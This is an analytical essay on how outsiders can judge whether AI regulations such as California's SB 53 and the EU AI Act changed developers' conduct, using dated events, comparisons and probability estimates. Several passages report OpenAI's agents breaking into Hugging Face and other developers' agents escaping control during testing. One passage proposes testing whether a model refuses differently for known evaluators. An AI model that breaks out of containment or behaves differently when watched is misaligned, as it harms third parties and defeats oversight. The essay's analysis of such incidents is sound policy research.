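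A product change can show that pressure worked, but not what the company agreed to. Customers lost access to these models for 19 days, and the date matches the order, so there is hardly any doubt about the cause. The terms on which the models returned are much less clear. Anthropic may have added safeguards, given the government access for testing, or persuaded officials that the order was a mistake.

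The accounts also differ on scope. Fortune reports an order concerning users abroad, while Lawfare describes a withdrawal of the models. If both are accurate, the company went further than the order required, perhaps because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones. In that case, an outsider inferring the order from the withdrawal would have overestimated what the government demanded.

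The OpenAI case is harder to interpret from outside because developers often release models in stages for commercial or technical reasons. If nobody had reported the request, the limited launch would not have suggested government involvement. An unknown number of similar requests may have left no trace that outsiders could recognise.

The rule behind this pressure is partly hidden. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare argues that this is a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Without the text, an analyst can't write criteria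 for checking compliance, and can record at most that a company appears to have cooperated with the government, not that it complied with a rule.

Federal Trade Commission (FTC) consumer protection investigations can also leave public traces. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball, 2026) mentions press reports that the FTC was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers. The FTC normally keeps investigations confidential, but if a company formally asks it to cancel or narrow a demand for documents, the petition generally becomes public. The public record therefore includes companies that fought the agency's demands but omits those that answered them quietly, the same distortion as in the EU's August round.

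European data protection has a longer history of product changes after private pressure. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the Irish Data Protection Commission asked it to wait. The regulator welcomed the pause and attributed it to intensive discussions with the company. It issued no order or fine. Campaigners had filed complaints in 11 countries a week earlier, so the regulator's request was probably not the only pressure. Meta began the training in May 2025, with clearer notices and a simpler objection form. Outsiders can compare the plan Meta dropped with the one it carried out to get a rough idea of what the private talks achieved.

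Google similarly postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023, when the Irish regulator complained that it had not received enough information. It launched Bard there a month later with added privacy controls. In both cases the company changed its plans only in Europe, which pointed to a European cause. A worldwide change is more ambiguous, since a technical fault or a business decision could explain it equally well.

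When a product changes suddenly, the analyst should record the date, the countries affected, the company's explanation at the time and how the product differs if it returns. The analyst can also ask the regulator a narrow question, such as whether it had contacted the company before the change. Regulators that refuse to discuss an open case may confirm contact once the company has acted.

### Securities filings, document requests and staff

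A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe its important legal proceedings, including any it knows a government authority is planning. These filings are more reliable than a blog post because misleading investors can lead to lawsuits and penalties. Several frontier developers are now becoming subject to these rules. Fortune reported in June that OpenAI had made a confidential filing for a share sale, that Anthropic was preparing one, and that SpaceX, which runs the Grok chatbot, had just listed. The public can't see a confidential filing at first, but the company must publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors.

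These filings will be more useful for tracking European enforcement than California's. A company has to disclose what would matter to an investor. The EU's maximum fine clearly would, but California's is so much smaller that a company might never disclose a private warning under SB 53. Lawyers can also reasonably leave out a request for information, because it is not yet a legal proceeding. Many companies include a standard sentence saying that they receive inquiries from regulators from time to time. Comparing successive filings helps, because a new sentence that identifies a regulator or a subject is stronger evidence of contact than one that appears every year.

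Freedom-of-information requests seldom produce the content of an ongoing case. California exempts the reports that developers send under SB 53 from public records requests, and US agencies can usually withhold records whose release would interfere with an investigation. The EU's access rules have similar exceptions for inspections and commercial interests. A request for a list of documents, with dates and subject lines, is more likely to succeed than a request for the documents themselves. If an agency says it is withholding 14 letters, the requester learns that those letters exist, though an agency can avoid revealing this by refusing to confirm or deny that it has any records.

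The Commission also publishes a register of meetings between its senior officials and lobbyists. The register excludes meetings held as part of formal administrative procedures, so it is better for finding early, informal contact than for following an enforcement case. If it lists several meetings in spring and none in autumn, contact may have moved into a formal procedure rather than ended.

Budgets and staffing limit how much hidden enforcement is possible. Suppose an office has 30 officials who can examine AI models, and a serious private inquiry occupies two of them for six months. The office can handle at most 30 inquiries a year, and fewer if the same people also answer questions and write guidance. A claim that an office with five such officials is quietly supervising dozens of developers in depth is not credible. Staffing sets only an upper limit, because a well-staffed office may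 still do little.

An agency's new positions and tools show what it is preparing for. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. More of the office's private cases may therefore begin with a tip.

Employees can sometimes describe contact that neither the regulator nor the company will confirm, but few of them see all of it. The lawyers who handle a regulator's letter usually have a professional duty to keep it confidential. An engineer may be able to confirm that a manager ordered the team to stop a training run or add a safeguard, but not that a regulator prompted the order, unless the order said so. The analyst should ask what the person saw, when, and in which document, then look for a different kind of evidence, such as a filing or a dated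 product change.

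## Testing whether the rule caused the behaviour

To show that a rule changed a company's behaviour, an analyst has to estimate what the company would have done without the rule. Proof that a regulator contacted the company does not show that the contact had any effect. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened, so they use a stand-in, and four kinds are available for AI rules.

| Comparison | Example in AI | What can mislead |
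|---|---|---|
| Before and after a date | Safety reports before and after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 | Companies act early, or something else happens at the same time |
| Above and below a legal threshold | Models trained with slightly more and slightly less than 10^26 operations | Companies can choose their side of the line |
| Covered and uncovered companies or countries | Signatories and non-signatories of the EU's code; features sold in the US but not the EU | Companies that volunteer differ from those that don't |
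| Watched and unwatched moments | One model tested through known evaluators' accounts and through ordinary ones | The accounts may differ in other ways |

### Before and after a date

For SB 53, a simple measure is the number of days between a model's public release and its full safety report, which the analyst can calculate for every release in 2025 and 2026. Google took about three weeks to post even a short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and OpenAI posted none for GPT-4.1. If delays like these ended in January 2026 and had not already been shrinking, the law is a plausible cause.

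However, companies had known the text of the law since September 2025, and a careful one would have changed its practices before the deadline. It is safer to plot the whole series and look for a break at the signing date as well as at the deadline.

The EU's duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and its power to fine companies began on 2 August 2026. A company that changed its behaviour at the first date was probably responding to the duties, and one that waited for the second was probably responding to the fines. But the second date fell 12 days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so a company that tightened its security in August 2026 could have been reacting to either event. Duties unrelated to hacking, such as having a copyright policy, are a better test.

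### How a fine on one plant affected the others

Researchers can also use the date of a regulator's action against a single company to measure general deterrence, meaning the effect on other companies. Shimshack and Ward (2005) did this for water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. Because a fine shows every mill in a state how tough its regulator is, they estimated how a mill's chance of a violation changed in the year after the regulator fined that mill, and how it changed after the regulator fined a different mill in the same state.

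One additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds over the following year. The effect was almost as strong on the other mills as on the fined mill. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

Suppose a state has 50 mills, each with a 2% chance of a violation in any month, or about 12 violations a year in total. If a fine on one mill cuts violations across the state by two-thirds, it prevents eight a year. If the fined mill was typical, it accounts for only about 0.2 of those eight, so a study of that mill alone would miss nearly all of the benefit. The 2% rate is realistic, since about 98% of plants met the limit on suspended solids. Fines can therefore be part of the reason an industry has a very good record.

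Regulators tend to fine mills after a bad spell, and a bad spell often ends by itself. This would exaggerate the fine's effect on the fined mill, but it does not easily explain why the other mills improved almost as much. A stronger objection is that a state may also step up inspections when it starts issuing fines. The finding about non-monetary sanctions has some relevance to AI, where most early enforcement consists of letters and meetings. However, mills had learned over a long time which letters they could ignore, and AI companies do not yet have that experience.

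California's lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 is the nearest AI equivalent of such a fine. An analyst could record what Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had disclosed by that date about how they contain agents during testing, then look for changes over the next year. But AI companies also faced other pressure that month. Two days after the lawsuit, the state released recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Nonprofits also sued five groups of companies. If Google improves its containment in 2027, the analyst could credit California's pressure in general but not the lawsuit in particular.

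### Companies and countries outside the rule

When a trend affects everyone, companies outside a rule show how much would have changed without it. The usual calculation is

effect = change among covered companies − change among uncovered companies.

Suppose the share of releases with a published outside test rises from 60% to 85% among companies that signed the EU's code of practice, and from 40% to 55% among those that did not. Comparing the final figures gives an apparent effect of 30 percentage points. But the signatories started 20 points ahead and both groups improved, so subtracting one group's change from the other's gives a smaller estimate of 25 − 15, or 10 points.

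The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed in parallel without the code. That is doubtful, because companies that expected to do the work anyway had less reason to refuse to sign. The AI Act also binds non-signatories, and the code is only one way of showing compliance, so the comparison measures the effect of signing, not the effect of the Act.

A company that accepted only part of the code makes a better comparison. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. If xAI's safety disclosures then improved and its copyright disclosures did not, a general change in the company's attitude would be unlikely to explain this, though a difference in cost between the two kinds of disclosure still could.

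Comparisons between countries work best for products. If a feature is available in the US but missing in the EU, something about the EU probably mattered, though not necessarily the AI Act. When Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones in 2024, it blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The analyst can check whether the feature is also missing in Switzerland, which is outside the EU but has similar languages and customers. If it is available there, translation and demand are poor explanations for its absence in the EU.

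Companies can also hide a rule's effect by applying the rule everywhere. If a developer starts watermarking text for all its users because the EU requires it, a comparison of American and European users will show no effect, even though the law caused the change in both places. Comparing the company's behaviour before and after the law is more useful in that case.

### Watched and unwatched days

The US Clean Air Act lets many places measure particle pollution only once every six days, on a schedule published in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data covering all six days and found that the air in those places was significantly worse on days without monitoring.

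The six-day schedule helps rule out other explanations. Monitored days fall on each weekday exactly once every 42 days, so neither commuting nor weekend shutdowns can produce the gap. Zou traced it to short reductions in pollution on monitored days, especially in dirty periods when a city risked failing the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the tenth of counties with the largest gaps were closely associated with two industries, wood products and mining, which may help inspectors decide where to look but does not identify a plant that cheated.

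Someone who controls the monitor can also switch it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of monitors that showed the pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Gaps in a company's own records may therefore be evidence too, if they coincide with periods when a bad reading was most likely.

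SB 53 requires regular summaries of internal risk, and a developer could similarly suspend its riskiest uses shortly before each assessment and resume them afterwards. Outsiders cannot see this but an employee could, so an analyst who interviews staff should ask whether permissions change around reporting dates.

Outsiders can run their own version of this test on a public model. Suppose an analyst sends 200 dangerous requests through an account the company knows belongs to an evaluator, and the same 200 through ordinary accounts. If the model refuses 95% of the first set and 88% of the second, the 7-point gap is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The analyst must also check that all the accounts had the same model version, country and subscription. This comparison needs only one company, because the analyst can make as many requests as the budget allows.

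### Models below the threshold: avoidance or cheaper training

Researchers can compare models on either side of a legal threshold because a model just above the line should resemble one just below it in everything except how the law treats it. In December 2026, however, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 operations. SB 53 defines frontier models as those trained with more than that. Anthropic may have kept its models small to escape the law, or good models may have come to need less compute to train.

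The answer depends first on whether Anthropic and the statute count the same things. SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, counts the computing for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold of 10^26 operations by doing a small first run and a lot of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's figure also includes this later training, according to a clarification by its co-founder Sam McCandlish that *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays on LessWrong. The statute does not mention failed experiments, or the computing behind a larger model whose output helps to train a smaller one. A company could thus use far more than 10^26 operations to produce a model and still argue that the model is below the threshold.

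Releasing a small model also does not exempt a company from SB 53. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), a developer is covered once it has trained, or begun to train, a single frontier model. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same LessWrong thread, thinks Anthropic's largest models probably exceeded the threshold, which is compatible with the word "most". If so, Anthropic would still need a framework for those models, but it would owe no SB 53 release report for the smaller ones.

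| Evidence | If Anthropic avoided the threshold | If training became cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per model | Several models just under 10^26 | A wide spread, many far below |
| Timing | A sudden drop after the law passed in September 2025 | A gradual decline that began earlier |
| Ability | Models weaker than the company could have built | Models that match older, larger ones |
| Other developers | Only those that SB 53 covers shrink their models | Developers beyond California's reach do the same |
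| Reports on smaller models | Thinner than for larger ones | The same |
| Planning documents | Discussion of the legal threshold | Discussion of cost and speed |

Bunching just below the line is the most useful sign if a company publishes the figures. Suppose model sizes were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10^25 and 10^27 operations. Only about 5% would fall between 0.8 × 10^26 and 10^26, and four of ten models would land there by chance about once in a thousand tries. A cluster would still need a closer look, as xAI's score slightly under its own dishonesty limit did.

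Anthropic's disclosures fit cheaper training better than avoidance of the law. backslashN quotes the company as saying that in many cases its models used "considerably less" than the threshold, and a developer that only wanted to escape the law would have had no reason to stop so far short of it. Avoidance would also have saved little. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk from 10^25 operations, so a Claude model between the two thresholds keeps its heavier European duties. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That spending also suggests that the models were not kept small by a lack of money, though much of it pays for serving customers, and smaller models are cheaper to serve.

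All of this rests on the company's own account, which Kaplan's published curve cannot confirm. The curve shows how well models predict text after the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, which the statute counts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company allocates its computing and bringing in outside evaluators with access to internal data. An evaluator would need the figure for each model and the date the company set it, not just totals by category.

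The disclosure matters even if nobody avoided the threshold. Nesov had estimated the initial training of the Opus 4 models at about three times the threshold, and now thinks several of them were probably below it. Someone who relied on the earlier estimate could have recorded a missing SB 53 report as a violation when no report was due. By 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition. If the state lowers the threshold and new models promptly appear just below the new one, avoidance will become a much more likely explanation.

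### Safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI tightened its controls in the weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The law was one of several pressures on the company at the time that could explain the change, and the dates help to separate them.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | SB 53 takes effect |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the attack |
| 2 August | The Commission gains the power to fine |
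| 18 August | OpenAI reports new monitoring and a pause in some training |
| Early September | California announces a formal investigation |
| End of September | California serves a subpoena |
| 16 November | California sues |

The subpoena and the lawsuit came too late to cause the August safeguards. OpenAI's lawyers may have expected both, but any company's lawyers would after such an incident, so the effect of that expectation is hard to separate from the effect of the incident itself.

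SB 53 had been in force for more than six months without producing these safeguards. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the attack did not trigger the law's reporting duty either. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This weakens the case that SB 53 was the cause but does not rule it out, because the law also obliges OpenAI to follow its own published framework. In August OpenAI was deciding whether the framework's rule for "Critical" models applied to its upcoming model Astra. The law may therefore have made it harder for the company to depart from what it had promised.

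The incident is harder to separate from the publicity. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. Almost as soon as OpenAI discovered the problem, then, it had little chance of keeping the matter private. Its blog post on the attack already acknowledged a need for stronger protections and monitoring.

Incidents that stayed private for longer would help separate the effect of an incident from the effect of publicity. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI's agents had carried on a breakout for months before the attack, and California alleges that the company lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If OpenAI tightened its controls soon after it learned of these earlier events, incidents alone were enough to make it act. If it knew of them and changed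 little until July, it acted because of publicity or the harm to another company. The outside investigators whom OpenAI admitted could not settle this because, according to Mission Local, they had agreed not to examine whether it acted appropriately on what it knew and when. The documents that California has demanded might settle it.

Comparing OpenAI with other developers provides a second check. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI. If they adopted comparable monitoring before any government sued them, lawsuits were not necessary to prompt the change. If a developer with no known breakout did the same, it was probably learning from its rivals' trouble or worrying about regulators.

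On current evidence, the most likely main causes of the August safeguards are the break-in and its exposure, along with Astra's growing abilities, which OpenAI cited. The law probably played a smaller part. If OpenAI adopts, after 16 November, the specific testing practices that California has asked the court to order, the lawsuit would better explain that change. OpenAI's request for a tougher SB 53 is weak evidence that its views have changed, since the request required little of it and a stricter law would also bind its competitors.

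### When there are too few companies

There are so few frontier developers that some comparisons cannot reach statistical significance. Suppose a rule covers three of six companies, and exactly those three change their conduct. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so if the changes had nothing to do with the rule, the chance of this perfect match is one in 20, or 5%. The chance is one in 15, or about 7%, if the rule covers two companies, and one in six if it covers one. A single company that changes for its own reasons would weaken even these results. The calculation also assumes each company was equally likely to be covered, which is false when companies choose whether to sign a code.

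Counting releases instead of companies adds little information, because ten on-time safety reports from Google may all reflect one policy. Statistics become useful again when the question is about one company's product and the analyst can test it hundreds of times.

An analyst can compare a few cases by date. Before looking closely at what the company did, the analyst lists every plausible cause and the earliest date it could have had an effect. The analyst then finds out when the company decided on the change, which may be months before it announced it, and rules out any cause that came later. Comparing the company with a similar one that lacked one of the causes can show whether that cause was needed. The analyst can also check whether the change went exactly as far as the rule requires, since a company acting for its own reasons would rarely stop there.

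This method can rule out causes, sometimes until only one is left, but it cannot measure the size of an effect or predict what another company will do. It worked for Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026, which followed a dated federal order. It also works for the separate compliance framework that Anthropic released in December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic wrote the framework for that law, so the law clearly caused it. Whether the law also changed how Anthropic tests its models needs separate evidence.

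## Reaching a verdict: the EU duty to publish a summary of training data

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This duty is a good test case for the whole procedure because compliance produces a public document, the duty began a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaching it, and researchers have counted the summaries several times.

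### What a summary must contain

Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training data, using an official template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a provider to identify the model, give the date it went on the EU market, and place the amount of text, images, audio and video in one of three broad size bands. The provider must also describe each kind of source, including public datasets, licensed material, websites it scraped, its own users' data and the output of other AI models. The last part of the template covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

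Providers must give far more detail about some sources than others. For licensed material, the provider states only whether it has any and of what type. It must name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. If it scraped websites itself, it must name its crawlers and list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The domain list is the most useful part of the summary for copyright holders, because a newspaper or forum could find little else there to show whether a company had used its pages.

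Providers must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the EU market. For models launched before 2 August 2025, the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives providers until 2 August 2027. Open-source models are not exempt. One summary may cover several models only if its content would be identical for each, and it must name them all.

For each model, an analyst can check whether a summary exists, whether it came out by launch, and whether it fills in the required fields. Providers must also report accurately, but outsiders can rarely test that. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, usefully compares early summaries but wrongly describes the template as requiring no dataset names. An analyst who relied on that description would pass a summary with required names missing.

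### Who has published, and when

For the first five months, researchers could find no summary from the largest developers. In December 2025, *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, an opinion piece from the European think tank Open Future, quoted everything that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had written about the training data of their new models, which was one paragraph each. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that they had found four labelled summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. They also found a similar but unlabelled file for Microsoft's Phi-4.

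Shortly before enforcement began on 2 August 2026, Maynard counted 11 models with summaries, from seven providers. On 7 August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries. The lab is a research group at Trinity College Dublin to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong. On 2 December its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries. The lab named another 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none.

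It grades each summary from A+ to F on transparency (how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is) and on usefulness (how easily people can find and understand it). The table gives its results for ten large providers.

| Provider | Signed the EU code? | When researchers first found a summary | Summaries found | Models without one | Grades for transparency and usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
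| Anthropic | Yes | By 7 August 2026 | 9 | 6 | C to C+; D+ |
| Google | Yes | By the end of July 2026 | 2 | 14 | C+; C |
| IBM | Yes | Never | 0 | 4 | None |
| Microsoft | Yes | January 2026, unlabelled | 20 | 1 | D to C+; F to C |
| Mistral | Yes | By 7 August 2026 | 5 | 2 | C; C |
| OpenAI | Yes | By the end of July 2026 | 7 | 4 | C+; D+ |
| ByteDance | No | After 7 August 2026 | 4 | 0 | C; D to D+ |
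| DeepSeek | No | After 7 August 2026 | 1 | 0 | D+; D+ |
| Meta | No | By the end of July 2026 | 3 | 0 | C; D+ |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | By 7 August 2026 | 2 | 0 | C to C+; C |

The 63% you get by dividing 80 by 126 is not a compliance rate. Microsoft published a quarter of the 80 summaries, and several of those cover models from 2023 and 2024, such as Phi-2 and Phi-3, which need no summary until August 2027. The number of missing summaries may have grown partly because the lab planned to start treating related models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, as separate ones. GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the duty began, is on neither list.

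In August the lab also found that no summary listed the websites the provider had crawled. Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not say which edition, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. Mistral did not name its crawlers.

### Before and after the power to fine

OpenAI is the easiest company to compare before and after 2 August because its documents are dated. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. Both are first versions. GPT-5.2 had been out since December 2025, and OpenAI had updated the system card for GPT-5.5 on 24 April. The GPT-5.2 summary was therefore about seven months late, and the GPT-5.5 summary at least three. If each had been late only because it took a long time to write, they would more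 likely have come out months apart than a day apart.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, a day after the company confirmed the model's "Critical" label, so this one may have been on time. The lab gave it the same grades as the two from July. OpenAI seems to have become more punctual after enforcement began without disclosing more.

Anthropic has published nine summaries, all for models from spring 2026 onward. The lab found none for six Claude models that the company launched between August 2025 and early 2026.

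Maynard attributes most of the summaries that were missing early on to the 2027 deadline for older models. Maynard also lists Claude Fable 5 as missing a summary, but the deadline can't explain that case because Anthropic launched the model in June 2026.

The difference in the table between companies that signed the EU's code of practice and companies that didn't mostly reflects how the lab compiled the list. The six full signatories have 31 models without a summary, and the other four companies have none. But in August the lab reported that it could find a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, and named Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Moonshot and Xiaomi among those that had recently released models. None of these five appears on either December list. Adding their models to those without a summary would make the non-signatories' advantage shrink or disappear.

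Signing the code should make little difference to this duty anyway, because the Commission describes the code in its FAQ as dealing with other obligations. The comparison does show that companies outside the code also published summaries. xAI refused to sign the transparency chapter and still published one, which suggests that the law, not the code, was the cause.

ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent appeared on the lab's list only after the Commission sent its August information requests. Borak reported that some of these went to companies in Asia. The requests may have prompted the three companies' summaries, but the Commission has not named the recipients, and the lab may have found the summaries some time after they were published.

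### Weighing the five explanations

This example uses a large developer with OpenAI's history. It published nothing using the template while it was releasing new models, then published summaries within days of 2 August 2026, and those summaries lacked the required list of domains. The figures below are illustrative judgements of how likely each fact would be under each explanation. All five explanations start at 20% to keep the arithmetic simple.

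| Explanation | No summary for months | Summary within days of 2 August | No list of domains | Probability after the first two facts | Probability after all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed under pressure | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 39% | 8% |
| Done anyway | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Met only on paper | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 47% | 77% |
| Avoided | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11% | 11% |
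| Ignored | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 2% | 4% |

The timing all but rules out "done anyway" and "ignored", but it fits both "obeyed under pressure" and "met only on paper". The missing domain list points to "met only on paper", since a company that meant to comply would probably have filled in the field that copyright holders most need.

That judgement is debatable, because the template lets a provider explain how to get the list instead of printing it, and a lawyer could sincerely believe that a general description is enough. If the chance that an obedient company omits the list is 0.40 instead of 0.10, "met only on paper" falls to 62% and "obeyed under pressure" rises to 26%. The order stays the same, but the conclusion is much less secure.

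The verdict "avoided" still has some probability because of cases like GPT-5.6, where OpenAI published a summary for Luna but not for Sol. If the two models have the same training data, one summary could cover both, provided it names both. If they don't, treating Sol as a version of Luna would be a way to avoid the duty.

The slow start could have been innocent confusion about the rules, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI resolved its confusion in the last week of July. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rules required, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that month that the Commission was itself still assessing whether some newer models had immediate obligations.

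In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort and colleagues reply that if small open-source teams could publish a good summary, rich companies could too. The comparison is only partly fair. Bria trains only on licensed material, which needs little disclosure, and Maynard's data show that the Swiss, Polish and Hugging Face teams did no crawling of their own, so they never had to compile the hardest field. But the large companies could have filled in the easier fields at launch.

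The verdict is different for those small teams. "Done anyway" is the most likely explanation, because they published months before anyone could fine them and openness is part of how they present themselves. The EU's template did shape the form of their disclosures.

Together, "obeyed under pressure" and "met only on paper" give an 85% probability that the law caused the large developer to publish. A general description of training data could also be a response to California's law, which requires one, but a document that uses the EU's own template and gives the date the model entered the EU market could hardly have another cause. OpenAI also attributes its summaries to Article 53(1)(d) on a help page.

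### Writing the verdict down

A usable verdict lists the companies and models it covers and gives the date of the latest evidence. It has a separate conclusion for each part of the duty and distinguishes whether the company met the rule from why. It also includes the finding that would overturn it, so that a reader a year later knows what to check first. For the large developers in the table, on the evidence available on 2 December 2026, it could read as follows.

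| Question | Verdict | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a summary exist? | Yes for many recent models, no for others | 90% that some required summaries are missing | Summaries for the listed models, or a ruling that existing ones cover them |
| Did it come out by launch? | No, for most models launched before August 2026 | 95% | Archived copies from the launch dates |
| Does it have the required detail? | No, where the company scraped the web | 80% | A domain list published elsewhere, or a revised summary that contains one |
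| Is it accurate? | Unknown | None | Training records exposed by a lawsuit, a leak or an inspection |
| Why did they publish? | The law, and probably with the aim of meeting it on paper | 85% for the law, 75% for "on paper" | Full domain lists in the next round of summaries |

The third row has lower confidence than the second because it depends on one team's August reading of the documents. An analyst with one more day should open each company's newest summaries and look at the field for domains.

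Knowing that a developer complies does not show whether the rule does any good. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that accountability also requires knowing the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset, which a list of its contents does not give. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare data transparency rules to nutrition labels in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, and find that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. Open Future expects that complete domain lists would look nearly the same for every large developer, because all of them train on whatever public material they can reach. If so, copyright holders would learn less from full compliance than they hope.

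### When the right verdict is "cannot tell"

The AI Act also requires providers of systemic-risk models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and tampering. An outsider who applies the same procedure to this duty learns almost nothing about whether a company complies, because companies with excellent security and companies with poor security publish similar paragraphs about it. The low scores Wang and colleagues gave for weight security measured only disclosure.

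The absence of a known theft is only weak evidence that a company is well protected. Suppose a well-protected company has a 1% chance each year of a theft that becomes public, and a badly protected one has a 10% chance. If we start with a 50% estimate that a company is well protected, a year without news of a theft raises it to about 52%. A skilled thief would also try to steal without the company noticing, so the real difference between the two chances may be smaller. The verdict should be "cannot tell", with a confidence level attached only to the claim that public evidence can't settle the matter.

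Access would change that, and the most informative kind is a test in which an independent team, with the company's permission, tries to steal the weights. Suppose good protection defeats such a team 90% of the time and poor protection 30%. If the estimated probability that the protection is good starts at 50%, a failed attempt raises it to 75% and a successful one lowers it to about 13%. The result is much less informative if the company can choose which tests to publish. The tester should therefore commit to publishing the outcome before starting, and someone other than the company should choose the tester, as the audits of Indian factories showed.

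Smaller disclosures would also help, such as how many employees can copy the weights, which outside standard the company follows, and when someone last checked. Wang and colleagues argue that companies could probably release some information of this kind without weakening their security. A former employee could confirm or contradict the number of employees who can copy the weights. These disclosures would not prove the weights safe, but they would give outsiders claims that could turn out to be false, which they now lack.

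### How verdicts go wrong

The easiest mistake is to count repeated reports as independent evidence. By early 2026, at least five sources had reported that the big developers had published no proper summaries, but they had not each done a separate search: Open Future, the study by Blankvoort and colleagues, their article about that study, Euractiv and Digital Watch. Digital Watch publishes short digests of other news. Blankvoort and colleagues cite Euractiv's January reporting as confirmation of their findings, and in March Euractiv ran a story about researchers who had trouble finding summaries. Maynard's later count was not fully independent either, because Maynard found several summaries by working backward from an academic survey.

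If a search is five times as likely to find nothing when a summary doesn't exist as when it does, one failed search raises the estimated probability that no summary exists from 50% to 83%. Counting five articles about that search as five separate searches raises it to 99.97%. Tracing each report to whoever did the search, and counting searches instead of articles, avoids this error.

Grades can also make companies that published a weak summary look worse than companies that published none. IBM has no summary, so it has no grade and does not appear in the lab's ranking, while DeepSeek and Midjourney, which published weak ones, are near the bottom. An analyst should list companies that published nothing in the same table as the rest.

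The lab also scores the template's optional fields as if they were mandatory, to encourage providers to disclose more. That is a sensible aim for a campaign to improve the summaries, but a summary with everything the law requires could still get a C. The lowest grade, an F for usefulness, went to Phi-4, a model so old that its summary isn't due until 2027. One of the lab's two evaluators checked the other's scores, so the lack of recorded disagreement is weak evidence that independent scorers would have agreed.

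Companies can learn what graders look for. The AI Accountability Lab gave OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 94% for consistency but only 48% for overall usefulness. The summary follows the structure of the template, which takes little effort. Trackers should publish their criteria, but as they do, a good score on the easy items will mean less each year. There is no sign yet that this has distorted the top grades. The Swiss team told the researchers it would use their findings in its next summary, but that summary received a slightly lower grade for transparency than the first.

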